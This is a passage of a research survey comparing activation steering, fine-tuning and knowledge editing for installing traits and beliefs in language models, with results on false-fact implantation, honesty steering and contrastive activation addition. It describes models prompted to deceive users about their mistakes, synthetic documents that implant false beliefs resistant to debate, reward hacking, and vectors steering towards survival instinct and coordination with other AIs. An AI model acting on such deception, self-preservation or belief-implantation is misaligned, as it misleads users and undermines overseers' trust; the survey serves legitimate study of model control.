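With precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.6, F1 is 0.72. Random guessing among eleven characters would give about 0.09.

Traits set by a system prompt held poorly when the model was told to drop them, and the model often went back to generic assistant prose. Steered traits held much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Trained traits held best on average across the three models, and distillation followed by introspection worked better than distillation alone.

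A further test put the pressure into the conversation itself. The original, unmodified model answered the first request in its usual voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and a trained version had to continue. These are the F1 scores for that second answer:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

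Introspection clearly helps a character recover from a turn in which the assistant was someone else. But both rows of the table are trained models, so we can't tell from it whether a steered model would recover as well. The closest evidence is Stickland and colleagues' prefill attack, which also attributes words to the model that it didn't write. Steering and DPO had nearly the same results under that attack.

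Steered answers were often harder to read. When asked whether vaccines are just a way for doctors to make money, the Llama steered to be sarcastic produced capital letters and a very long chain of hyphenated words, while the trained one congratulated the user on another brilliant discovery from the internet. Maiya and colleagues had GLM 4.5 Air compare pairs of answers to the 500 prompts and pick the more coherent one, given the intended character. They kept only the judgments that didn't change when they swapped the order of the answers. The trained model's answers were judged more coherent than the steered model's in 78.4% of comparisons on Llama, 94.4% on Qwen and 82.1% on Gemma. They were also judged more coherent than answers produced with a system prompt in 89.2% of comparisons on Llama and 93.4% on Qwen, but in only 56.5% on Gemma.

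Training also did some damage. Maiya and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks on three of the trained characters and reported notable losses only for the misaligned one, whose constitution encourages subtly wrong answers. This slightly understates the losses, because Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with the flourishing one. Most other changes for those two characters were small, and a few scores rose. The benchmarks were run only on trained models, so the comparison of side effects depends on the coherence verdicts.

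### Is the comparison fair to steering?

About half of the eight counter-instructions ask the model, in varying words, to be itself. A model that has become sarcastic by default follows such an instruction by staying sarcastic. The introspection stage makes this more likely, because it trains the model on thousands of texts about who it is. Maiya and colleagues intended something like this, hypothesizing that a deeply learned trait should replace the model's expectation of how the assistant behaves when it isn't playing a role. Staying sarcastic when told to be itself is different from resisting an order to be neutral, but the reported score averages over both kinds of instruction.

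They have separate evidence that training changed the default. They told models to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had a judge guess the choice from the answer. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits for each model. Training with the loving constitution made the three models' preferences much more similar, raising the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

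The experiment developed its steering much less thoroughly than its training. Training used about 14 million tokens of varied text for each character, while the steering vector came from answers to a single request to talk about anything. Maiya and colleagues chose the steering strengths by hand (0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma), adjusting them until the answers looked similar. They reasonably regard the need for this as a drawback of steering, but it also means that the starting strengths were matched by one person's judgement rather than by measurement. They also steered three quarters of the layers at once. Du and colleagues found that steering too many layers makes models collapse into repetition, and the vaccine answer looks like a mild case of this.

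Steered Qwen lost the character under pressure and did worst of the three models on coherence. This suggests that the vector itself was bad, since a good vector applied too weakly should have produced faint but readable answers. Raising the strength would probably have made the text worse without making the trait hold under pressure. A difference of means taken from varied prompts, at one well-chosen layer, might have done better.

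The classifier has biases in favour of both training and steering. It learned from all four methods, two of which were the half-trained and fully trained models, so half its examples of each character came from fine-tuning. That could make trained answers easier for it to recognise. But exaggerated steered prose is easy to spot, and the classifier measures whether a character is recognisable, not how strongly it shows. It also has no option for "no character", so a single leftover mannerism may be enough for a correct label. Maiya and colleagues warn of possible bias and circularity in model-based scoring. The coherence judge, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the answers that the trained models learned to imitate, so it may have given higher scores to prose like its own.

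I don't think these problems overturn the ranking of methods on small models, since the gap in coherence between 78% and 94% is large. But they limit the ranking to one steering recipe, which wasn't strong, and to models under ten billion parameters.

### Vectors that override the prompt

Better vectors can clearly override a contrary prompt. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used the AxBench task of getting a model to bring a concept into every answer. They had another model rewrite ordinary requests to forbid the concept as well, and averaged the results over 50 concepts. A high overall AxBench score (on a scale of 0 to 2) here means that the model gave a good answer that included the concept despite the ban.

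The experiments compared two ways of applying a vector. One adds it at every token of the prompt and the answer. The other adds it only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and not while the model writes its answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B, with vectors trained on preference pairs. The last column is accuracy on a small version of the GSM8K maths problems, where the unmodified model gets 97%.

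| Method | Score when the prompt forbids the concept | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt asking for the concept | 0.13 | 93.4% |
| Vector at every token, full strength | 0.93 | 6.9% |
| Vector at every token, 80% strength | 0.72 | 25.9% |
| Vector at every token, 50% strength | 0.14 | 77.6% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 0.78 | 79.2% |

Without the prohibition, prompting and both full-strength vectors scored between 0.98 and 1.10. The prohibition therefore removed most of the effect of prompting but barely reduced that of the every-token vector. The two Gemma-2 models in the study showed the same pattern.

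Steering also cut the model's arithmetic score from 97% to 7%. Some of the loss comes from strict marking, because Bao and colleagues gave no credit when a model steered towards programming wrote correct code instead of the answer, but that can't explain such a large fall. Halving the steering strength restored most of the maths, but the model then obeyed the instruction to drop the trait. This is probably partly because the trait was weaker at that strength even without the instruction.

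Steering only four tokens gave a much better trade-off, but it has a weakness with long prompts. On maths prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the four-token vector scored 0.36 for the concept on the smallest Gemma model, compared with 1.42 for the every-token vector. On Qwen2.5-32B the scores were much closer, at 1.02 and 1.28.

Bao and colleagues learned both the direction and the strength of their vectors by gradient descent on example answers, so their method counts as behavioural training. Their experiment shows that changing activations can override a prompt. It can't show that a vector computed from a simple measurement would do the same, and they didn't run the same test on a model with fine-tuned weights.

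### Restoring honesty and compassion

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, with vectors that do come from measurement. In their honesty scenarios, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. It ends with an instruction either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. The affected user then asks what happened.

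They collected the model's honest and dishonest answers in 50 scenarios and averaged the activations over each answer. They then used logistic regression, a simple classifier, to find the direction d that best separates the two sets and a boundary c between them. They did the same for compassion, using 50 emotionally difficult messages with compassionate and dismissive answers.

Their simplest method adds a fixed vector at one layer. Two others first check each token's component along d and act only if it falls below c. One moves such a token to a set target on the honest side. The other reflects it across the boundary:

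h′ = h + 2α(c − dᵀh)d, if dᵀh < c

Suppose c is 0 and α is 1. A token at −3 moves to 3, a token at −0.5 moves to 0.5, and a token at 2 stays where it is. A fixed addition of 4 would move those tokens to 1, 3.5 and 6, giving the largest value to the token that needed no correction.

All three methods raised Llama's scores under the hostile system prompt. Its honesty scores rose to between about 62 and 77 out of 100 on 112 new scenarios, and its compassion scores to between about 71 and 78 on 40 new messages. Herbster and colleagues describe these results as close to the model's behaviour under a well-meaning prompt. Coherence stayed at roughly 87 or above at the best layers.

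The methods differed more in their side effects. Fixed addition lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks, while reflection preserved them best. Moving tokens to a target also preserved scores in most cases, but not for honesty steering on Llama. Tokens from ordinary prompts lay near or below the boundary there, so the method kept steering text that had nothing to do with lying.

All three methods sustained the trait in two sets of longer conversations. In 20 honesty scenarios, a simulated user asked about a different part of the concealed failure in each of five turns. In 40 compassion conversations, a simulated user in distress sought support for ten turns. With fixed addition, coherence declined over the ten compassion turns and the model repeated itself most. It repeated itself least with reflection.

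This test is easier than it may sound. The instruction to drop the trait stayed in the system prompt, and the simulated users never argued that the model should lie or be cold. Steering also acted on every new answer, and each honest reply stayed in the conversation as another example for the model to follow.

The vectors had an advantage in the main test because they came from the same contrast between good and hostile system prompts that the test used. Results on MASK, a separate benchmark that pressures models to lie, are more reassuring. Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% when steering moved tokens to the target, and to 75.5% with reflection. In *Among Us*, a game in which impostors must deceive the other players to win, steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the first method and to 80% with reflection.

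Herbster and colleagues didn't train a model to compare with the steered one, but their experiment still shows that training alone doesn't guarantee that a disposition will withstand a prompt. Llama-3.3-70B had already been trained extensively to be honest and helpful, yet one closing instruction made it deflect. Developers also train such models to obey system prompts, so two trained dispositions were in conflict. A vector computed from 50 scenarios restored what the prompt had suppressed.

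### How a vector and a prompt add up

Why does steering beat a prompt in one experiment and lose in another? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula that helps. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, that it should answer in line with a trait or that it shouldn't. If p is the probability of answering in line with the trait, the log-odds are

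L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds L are 0 when the trait's probability p is 50%, positive when the trait is more likely than not, and negative when it is less likely. In Bayesian reasoning, the final log-odds are the starting log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in the prompt supply evidence, while a steering vector shifts the starting log-odds.

If the log-odds rise in a straight line with the activation's component along the trait's direction, then adding m copies of the direction raises them by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. The full formula, with slightly simplified symbols, is

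L = b + a·m + g·N^k

Here b is the model's initial leaning, m is the steering strength and a is the effect of each unit of steering. N is the number of examples in the prompt that display the trait, and g scales their effect. The exponent k lies between 0 and 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. They put up to 128 example answers in the prompt and steered both towards and away from each trait, including narcissism, psychopathy and moral nihilism. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Its predictions of how many examples the trait needed to become more likely than not had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual numbers.

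With many examples in the prompt, the model showed the trait almost every time at every plotted steering strength, even when the vector steered against the trait.

The same arithmetic applies when the vector supports a trait and the text opposes it. The sign of the last term changes:

L = b + a·m − g·N^k

These numbers are invented for illustration. With b = −2, the unmodified model shows the trait 12% of the time. With g = k = 0.5, N opposing examples subtract half the square root of N from the log-odds. One vector adds 5 to the log-odds, and a stronger one adds 7.

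| Opposing examples | Text subtracts | Chance of the trait, vector adds 5 | Chance of the trait, vector adds 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 99% |
| 16 | 2 | 73% | 95% |
| 36 | 3 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 27% | 73% |
| 100 | 5 | 12% | 50% |
| 144 | 6 | 5% | 27% |

With the weaker vector, the trait starts at 95% and becomes less likely than not after 36 examples. In general the tipping point is

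N* = ((b + a·m) / g)^(1/k)

which gives (3 / 0.5)² = 36 for the weaker vector and (5 / 0.5)² = 100 for the stronger one. Raising the vector's contribution by 40% nearly triples the number of examples needed to overcome it. The two vectors looked almost equally good before the pressure began, at 95% and 99%, which is why matching traits on a score near the ceiling can hide a large difference in firmness.

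But a developer can't keep raising the steering strength indefinitely. Bigelow and colleagues found that the straight-line relation no longer holds when the vector gets too large, and Bao and colleagues' maths scores show that steering can also damage other abilities. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. The formula also assumes that a vector pushes every input the same way, but some inputs reverse its effect.

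Bigelow and colleagues tested accumulated examples rather than single commands. A blunt command might act like many examples at once, which would fit Bao and colleagues' results, where a fairly small reduction in a vector's strength was enough for the prohibition to override it. But this extends the formula beyond what the experiment established.

In the formula, a fixed vector's contribution never changes, so enough opposing text can always overcome it. Reflection should behave differently because it pushes harder the further a token's activation has moved towards the unwanted side. If the text drives the activation to −6, reflection returns it to 6. If the trait really depends on that one direction, more opposing text shouldn't weaken it, but ten friendly turns are too few to test this.

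Under the formula, training may only raise b, the initial leaning. It would then work like a fixed vector, and a trained and a steered model that start with equal log-odds should drop the trait after the same number of opposing examples. Training may also lower g, so that the model gives opposing text less weight, and the trained disposition would then last longer even from an equal start. Maiya and colleagues' average over eight counter-instructions can't distinguish these cases. Plotting the trait against the number of opposing examples would show which is right, if done for a trained and a steered copy of the same model.

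## Do edited beliefs hold up under questioning as well as trained ones?

A belief is a disposition too, because a model that believes a claim tends to assert it, reason from it and defend it when someone objects. Suppose a developer wants a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. If the model says 450°F when a user asks for the temperature but writes 350°F into the next recipe, the developer has changed little more than that answer.

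In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to install 24 false facts, including one about the temperature for baking a cake. They tested three methods separately on each fact: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). The SDF beliefs mostly held up under questioning, except those that contradicted basic knowledge. Prompted beliefs worked until someone challenged them, and the edits rarely produced a usable belief at all.

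### How an edit replaces a fact

Many editing methods descend from ROME (rank-one model editing), which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced. The first step is to find where the model stores a fact. Researchers corrupt the model's representation of the subject, then restore the original activations one at a time to see which ones bring back the correct answer. For ROME, this test pointed to the MLP modules in the early and middle layers.

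An MLP's contribution to the residual stream is, as before, a matrix times a vector, here v = Wk. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, follow earlier work in treating W as a store of keys and values. The key k encodes a subject and a relation (cakes, baking temperature), and the value v encodes the answer (350°F). An edit in the style of ROME then takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence about cakes and record the key k₁ at the last token of the subject.
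2. Find a value v₁ that makes the model answer "450°F" when it replaces the layer's normal output. ROME finds it by gradient descent, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains.
3. Change W so that k₁ produces v₁.

The second step optimises for a wanted output, which brings editing close to the border with training. But gradient descent finds only a single vector here, and the change to the weights follows by algebra. If r = v₁ − Wk₁ is the gap between the new value and the old one, the smallest change that closes it is

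Δ = r·k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

This is a column multiplied by a row, which is what "rank one" means.

Different facts have overlapping keys, so editing one fact can change another. In a made-up layer with W = (400, −50), each key has two entries and each value is a temperature. Bread has the key (1, 0), which gives 400, and cake has the key (1, 1), which gives 350. The smallest change to W that raises cake to 450 is adding (50, 50), but this also raises bread to 450.

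MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, therefore counts errors on other facts too. It chooses the Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

Here K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and new values of the edited facts, while K₀ and V₀ hold those of the facts to protect, typically 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer without any training loop:

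Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

However, reducing a model's error on the edited facts can increase its error on other knowledge. Fang and colleagues argue that editing methods have given too much weight to the edited facts, so that damage to other knowledge builds up over many edits.

AlphaEdit avoids the competition by restricting which changes are possible. It finds the directions that the protected keys don't use, called their null space, and builds a matrix P that keeps only the part of a change lying in those directions. Then ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and the protected facts keep their values whatever Δ is. The method can now concentrate on the new facts and minimise

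‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The second term keeps the change small, and when there have been earlier edits, a third term protects those. In the invented layer, bread uses only the first entry of the key, so AlphaEdit may change only the second entry of W. Leaving aside the term that keeps the change small, it adds (0, 100):

| W | Bread, key (1, 0) | Cake, key (1, 1) | Related question, key (1, 0.2) |
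|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (400, −50) | 400 | 350 | 390 |
| Smallest change: (450, 0) | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Null-space change: (400, 50) | 400 | 450 | 410 |

The last column represents a cake-related question, such as one about bakery ovens, whose key contains little of what distinguishes cake from bread. The null-space edit leaves bread unchanged, but it also barely affects this question. Real keys have thousands of entries, but an edit still affects an input at the edited layer only to the extent that the input's key overlaps with the direction of the change.

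Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B using CounterFact, a standard set of false facts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the new answer, preferred it when they reworded the question, and still answered correctly about neighbouring facts.

| Method | New answer | Reworded question | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8 | 11 | 89 |
| Fine-tuning | 83 | 68 | 47 |
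| ROME | 64 | 61 | 49 |
| MEMIT | 66 | 65 | 52 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 | 94 | 68 |

The protection is imperfect, as accuracy on neighbouring facts still fell by 21 points. One reason is that few directions are completely unused, so AlphaEdit also treats directions that the protected keys barely use as free. But it beat plain fine-tuning on all three measures, so editing is the better method by the tests that editing researchers usually use.

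### What follows from a changed fact

Those tests don't check most of what should change along with an edited fact. If an edit moves a famous tower to a city in another country, the model should also change its answers about which country the tower is in and which train goes there. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. The benchmark tests whether a model draws logical consequences from the new fact, combines it with other facts, recognises the subject under another name, and leaves alone the facts that should stay the same. A simple method that put the new fact in the prompt scored best, ahead of methods that changed the weights.

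Scores on this benchmark cover only edits that first pass a check that the new fact took hold, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out. In that paper's experiments, between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits in each condition passed. A method that fails on the hard edits can therefore score well on the easy ones that remain.

The ROME paper acknowledges a related limit. Its edits work in only one direction, so changing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" doesn't change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", and changing both takes two edits. The paper also doesn't investigate numerical beliefs, which would include beliefs about a baking temperature.

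### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts by how hard they should be for a model to accept. Nine were egregious, including the cake fact and the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. Five concerned events before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. One of these said that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, when in fact they rejected it. The last five concerned events after the cutoff, about which the model had no contrary information. These are the least informative, because even the unmodified model often chose the false version. The published list also includes the June 2025 shooting of Minnesota lawmakers, which really happened, so the list may mistakenly give the true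 version of some events.

Each fact came as a story of several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. In the cake story, professional bakers not only heat the oven to 450°F but also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The model was Llama 3.3 70B, and each copy received one fact by one of three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts, each as convincing as it could make it. The researchers kept the one that worked best when the model had to choose between a true and a false account.
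- **Editing.** They broke the story into single-sentence claims, had Claude rewrite each as a replacement ("The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F → 450F"), and applied them with AlphaEdit.
- **SDF.** A language model wrote 40,000 documents based on the story. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the lot. The synthetic half came to about 20 million tokens.

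SDF on its own makes a model bring up the new fact where it doesn't belong. The web pages reduced this, as did a fixed tag at the start of each synthetic document, which the model saw but did not learn to produce. The final models still mentioned their facts somewhat too often.

### Using the belief

The first group of tests checked whether the model would use the fact when not asked about it directly. For the cake fact, one task was to write code for a smart oven. Another question, which didn't mention cakes baking at 450°F, was about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. The model also had to estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false story or the truth better, and the researchers left out answers it couldn't place.

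Prompting and SDF did well on these tests, but less well with the egregious facts on practical tasks like the oven code. AlphaEdit largely failed. In the published cake estimate, the SDF model used the false temperature when reasoning about bakery budgets, even though none of its training documents looked like a request for an estimate. Prompting's good result agrees with RippleEdits, where stating the new fact in the prompt beat changing the weights.

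### Defending the belief

The second group of tests challenged the beliefs directly. In one, a system prompt told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught." In another, the model had to say what was wrong with a text that agreed with the false fact. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet debated the model for four turns, pointing out contradictions and trying to persuade it that the belief was false.

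Prompted beliefs dropped substantially under these tests, much as prompted characters did in Maiya and colleagues' experiment. SDF beliefs dropped only slightly under the instruction to doubt, and for most kinds of fact they also survived the critique and the debate. When the models were asked about the Kansas story under the instruction to doubt, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and edited models correctly answered that it had failed.

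The published Kansas debate is a weaker test than it sounds because the opponent never tells the SDF model that voters rejected the amendment, and only questions whether such a narrow win could have had such quick legal effects. Search results had much more effect than arguments. When Slocum and colleagues simulated a web search that returned the true account, SDF models' belief in the false one fell substantially. This is as much evidence about the influence of search results as about SDF, because a search that returned the false account also swayed the unmodified model, which knew the true one. The two effects were of similar size for most kinds of fact.

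More thinking made little difference to the beliefs. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to install six of the facts, including the cake one, in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps or to imagine having a full working day, and in one version they forced it to use a set number of tokens. Every version told it to look for contradictions. None of these methods consistently weakened the beliefs, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model only repeated itself. In the published example, Qwen's reasoning includes the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, weighs it against 450°F and settles on 450°F. The model reversed its position during reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. On egregious facts, these reversals were usually towards the truth.

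Beliefs in egregious facts held up worst throughout. The model trained on the gravity story used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when it had to criticise a text that stated it. Neither SDF nor prompting produced much belief in the egregious facts when models read the true and false accounts side by side. Slocum and colleagues could predict SDF's success fairly well from the probability the unmodified model gave the false answer, which explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Training thus adds to the model's existing leaning, and a strong leaning against the false claim is hard to overcome.

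Training a model on a claim does not always make the model believe it. When Slocum and colleagues labelled every document as false, the models still came to believe the more plausible facts. But when they trained a model on chats in which the system prompt told it to pretend that the story was true, and then removed the prompt, the model did not believe the story and seems to have learned to pretend instead.

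*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to believe whatever facts appear in a marked block of the system prompt, using a few hundred synthetic documents for each training fact. These models believed new facts more firmly than an ordinary model given the same prompt, but they gave way more under repeated objections in conversation than SDF models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

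SDF's success with facts may not extend to beliefs about how to behave. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used a similar method on Llama 3.3 70B, with about 200 million tokens of documents. These presented reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. If the model had absorbed this idea, learning to reward hack shouldn't have made it misbehave more broadly. The documents did not prevent this broader misbehaviour, even though they contained ten times as much text as those in the cake experiment.

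### Looking for the belief inside the model

A model might defend a claim while still representing it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations in one layer to predict whether a statement is true. They trained it on 200 statements unrelated to the installed facts, then applied it to multiple-choice questions with either the false or the true answer filled in. They counted an installed fact as believed only if the probe labeled the false answer true and the true answer false.

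Prompted and SDF beliefs both passed this test in most cases, again except for the most egregious facts. But the prompted beliefs that passed also collapsed under pressure, so passing the probe doesn't show whether a belief will last.

In a harder test, the researchers looked for any difference between installed falsehoods and real knowledge. They installed 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 subjects on which they hadn't trained it. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a new probe on the other 59 to separate true statements from false ones, then tested it on the one left out. They included true installed facts to keep the probe from simply detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

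This probe detected most of the false facts, whichever method had installed them. It missed only SDF facts about recent events: all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the true installed facts were left out of its training data, the probe detected more of the false facts about events before the cutoff.

A probe's ability to detect an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. When Slocum and colleagues analysed what their probe had detected, they found features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, which suggest doubt. But they also found features for how normal or surprising something is. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have detected the word choice of the language model that wrote them.

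### Did AlphaEdit get a fair chance?

AlphaEdit replaces one short answer with another, but Slocum and colleagues used it on whole stories, and many of the claims didn't fit that format. One was that the Kansas amendment passed "by a surprisingly narrow margin of vote of 52%-48%". If an editor shortens this to "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", the sentence no longer identifies the amendment. If the editor keeps the detail, the key recorded at the end of the subject also encodes the earlier part of the sentence, which ties the new answer to that wording. Slocum and colleagues tried to compensate by making many differently worded edits for each claim, but this didn't consistently improve the results.

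The objection is therefore only partly right. The central cake claim has the short subject and short answer that AlphaEdit needs, although Slocum and colleagues don't report separate scores for it. Editing methods had also struggled with ripple effects on RippleEdits, which uses single facts. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the key-value approach itself, which stores each fact as a separate entry and so gives the model no way to combine it with others.

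A more serious inequality is in the data. The SDF model was trained on 20 million tokens that spelled out the consequences of the false fact from many angles, while AlphaEdit received a list of claims. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of the story, the trained model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the tests of indirect use. A good part of SDF's success at baking estimates therefore comes from the variety of the documents, and training without that variety would have fallen short too. SDF was also far ahead of AlphaEdit on direct questions, where variety made little difference, and that gap could come from the method or from the amount of text.

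The size of the change to the weights probably isn't the reason. A rank-1 adapter did much worse than the usual rank-64 one after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes it also installed strong beliefs.

Fang and colleagues edit W, the matrix that turns the key into the value, but Slocum and colleagues describe editing the up-projection, an earlier matrix that helps to produce the key. The description may be mistaken, but if it is accurate, Slocum and colleagues tested a different edit from the published one.

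The beliefs didn't start out equally strong, which is the biggest problem with comparing their firmness. AlphaEdit performed poorly even without pressure, often installing one detail of a story and not the rest. So when the edited model gives the true result of the Kansas vote after being told to doubt, we can't tell whether the instruction dislodged the false belief or the edit never installed it. This is less of a problem when comparing SDF with prompting, because both worked well before the pressure began. A fair test would use facts that the edited model reliably asserts, and an SDF model that asserts them about as reliably before the debate. We would need a separate test to see whether either kind of belief outlasts further fine-tuning.

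### Newer ways to edit

Several recent methods try to make edits carry over to questions that depend on the edited fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examines questions that need two facts in a row, such as the city a tower is in and then that city's country. One cause of failure is that the model may work out the first answer only in its later layers, after the layer that holds the edited fact it needs next. The paper's remedy, Redundant Editing, writes the new fact into several layers. This raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a relative improvement of 96%, which implies a rise from about 16% to about 32%. The edited models still got roughly two in three questions wrong.

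*EngramEdit* (2026) stores new facts in a separate memory, which the model consults when the text contains certain short word sequences. In a comparison of eight methods on 3,000 questions, it was the most accurate when the models reasoned step by step, whether a question needed two, three or four facts. When the models had to answer immediately, the best method depended on the number of facts needed. Step-by-step reasoning probably helps *EngramEdit* because the model writes down the intermediate facts, and their wording then triggers the edited entries. Three of the other methods were less accurate with step-by-step reasoning.

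A memory that responds to particular words could still fail to respond to a question about bakery maintenance, which need not mention cakes or temperatures. The multi-step questions also test only whether a model can use a new fact, because none of them includes an argument that the fact is wrong.

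## Do steered and trained dispositions carry over equally to new situations?

Editing a fact in a language model often doesn't change its answers to differently worded questions that depend on that fact. Similarly, an installed disposition can appear only on prompts like those used to install it. The few studies that directly compare steering with training disagree about which carries over better to new situations. In a 2023 study, fine-tuning carried over more strongly for most traits, while steering had the larger effect in a 2026 study that tripled the strength of its steering vectors.

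Some tests of whether a disposition carries over are much harder than others. Suppose a researcher installs sycophancy with multiple-choice questions about politics, in which one option agrees with the user. The easiest test rewords the prompts or adds instructions to them. A harder one changes the format by dropping the options, so the model must write its own answer. The researcher can also change the domain and see whether the model flatters users about their diets. Experiments that change format and domain together are hard to compare with those that change only one.

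### From choosing a letter to writing an answer

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is difference-of-means steering built from multiple-choice questions. Researchers give the model each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the trait and once by the letter of the other answer, and record the activations at those letters.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried CAA on seven behaviours. They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the same questions, then tested both methods on open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 10, but some averages are below 1, so GPT-4 evidently gave some zeros.

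| Behaviour | Unmodified | Vector added | Fine-tuned towards it | Vector subtracted | Fine-tuned against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes by developers) | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 2.60 | 3.96 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
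| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 4.28 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.60 | 4.34 |

Fine-tuning raised five of the seven behaviours more than steering did, and lowered four of them more. Its clearest failure was on sycophancy, where training the model to be more sycophantic reduced its score to zero. With CAA, the refusal vector had almost no effect, and subtracting the coordination vector raised the score it should have lowered. Panickssery and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that CAA generalised in all cases.

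The failure on sycophancy may have to do with the test questions. For the other six behaviours, Panickssery and colleagues took held-out multiple-choice questions and removed the options, so only the format changed. For sycophancy, they wrote new questions by hand, including one from a user who wants to eat only dessert. The training questions came from datasets about politics and language-processing research, so the domain changed too. One behaviour is too little evidence that steering carries over better to a new domain, especially since steering raised the score by less than a point.

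The earliest results covered only sycophancy, and they started a dispute. Steering made the model more sycophantic than fine-tuning did. Supporters of steering argued that once a model picks the letter of the sycophantic answer almost every time, it has little left to learn from further training on those questions. A steering vector, they said, captures how the model's internal state differs between the two answers, which may include a general inclination to agree with people.

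Critics answered that training a model to pick letters is an odd way to change how it writes, and that training on written answers, or DPO on pairs of them, would be a fairer baseline. They also pointed out that developers usually want less sycophancy, and that both methods had brought it so close to zero that the test could not show a difference between them.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge part of this criticism. They didn't tune the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the loss for fine-tuning, and they suggest trying a loss that also penalises the unwanted answer. Fine-tuning already did better than steering on most behaviours, and tuning these settings would probably have improved its results further. But the steering in the table used only one layer and a multiplier of 1, while fine-tuning could change the whole model.

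### When steering works backwards

An average over many questions can hide failures on individual ones. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore examined single prompts, using CAA vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in a Llama and a Qwen model. They worked with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For each prompt they computed

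m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(other answer)

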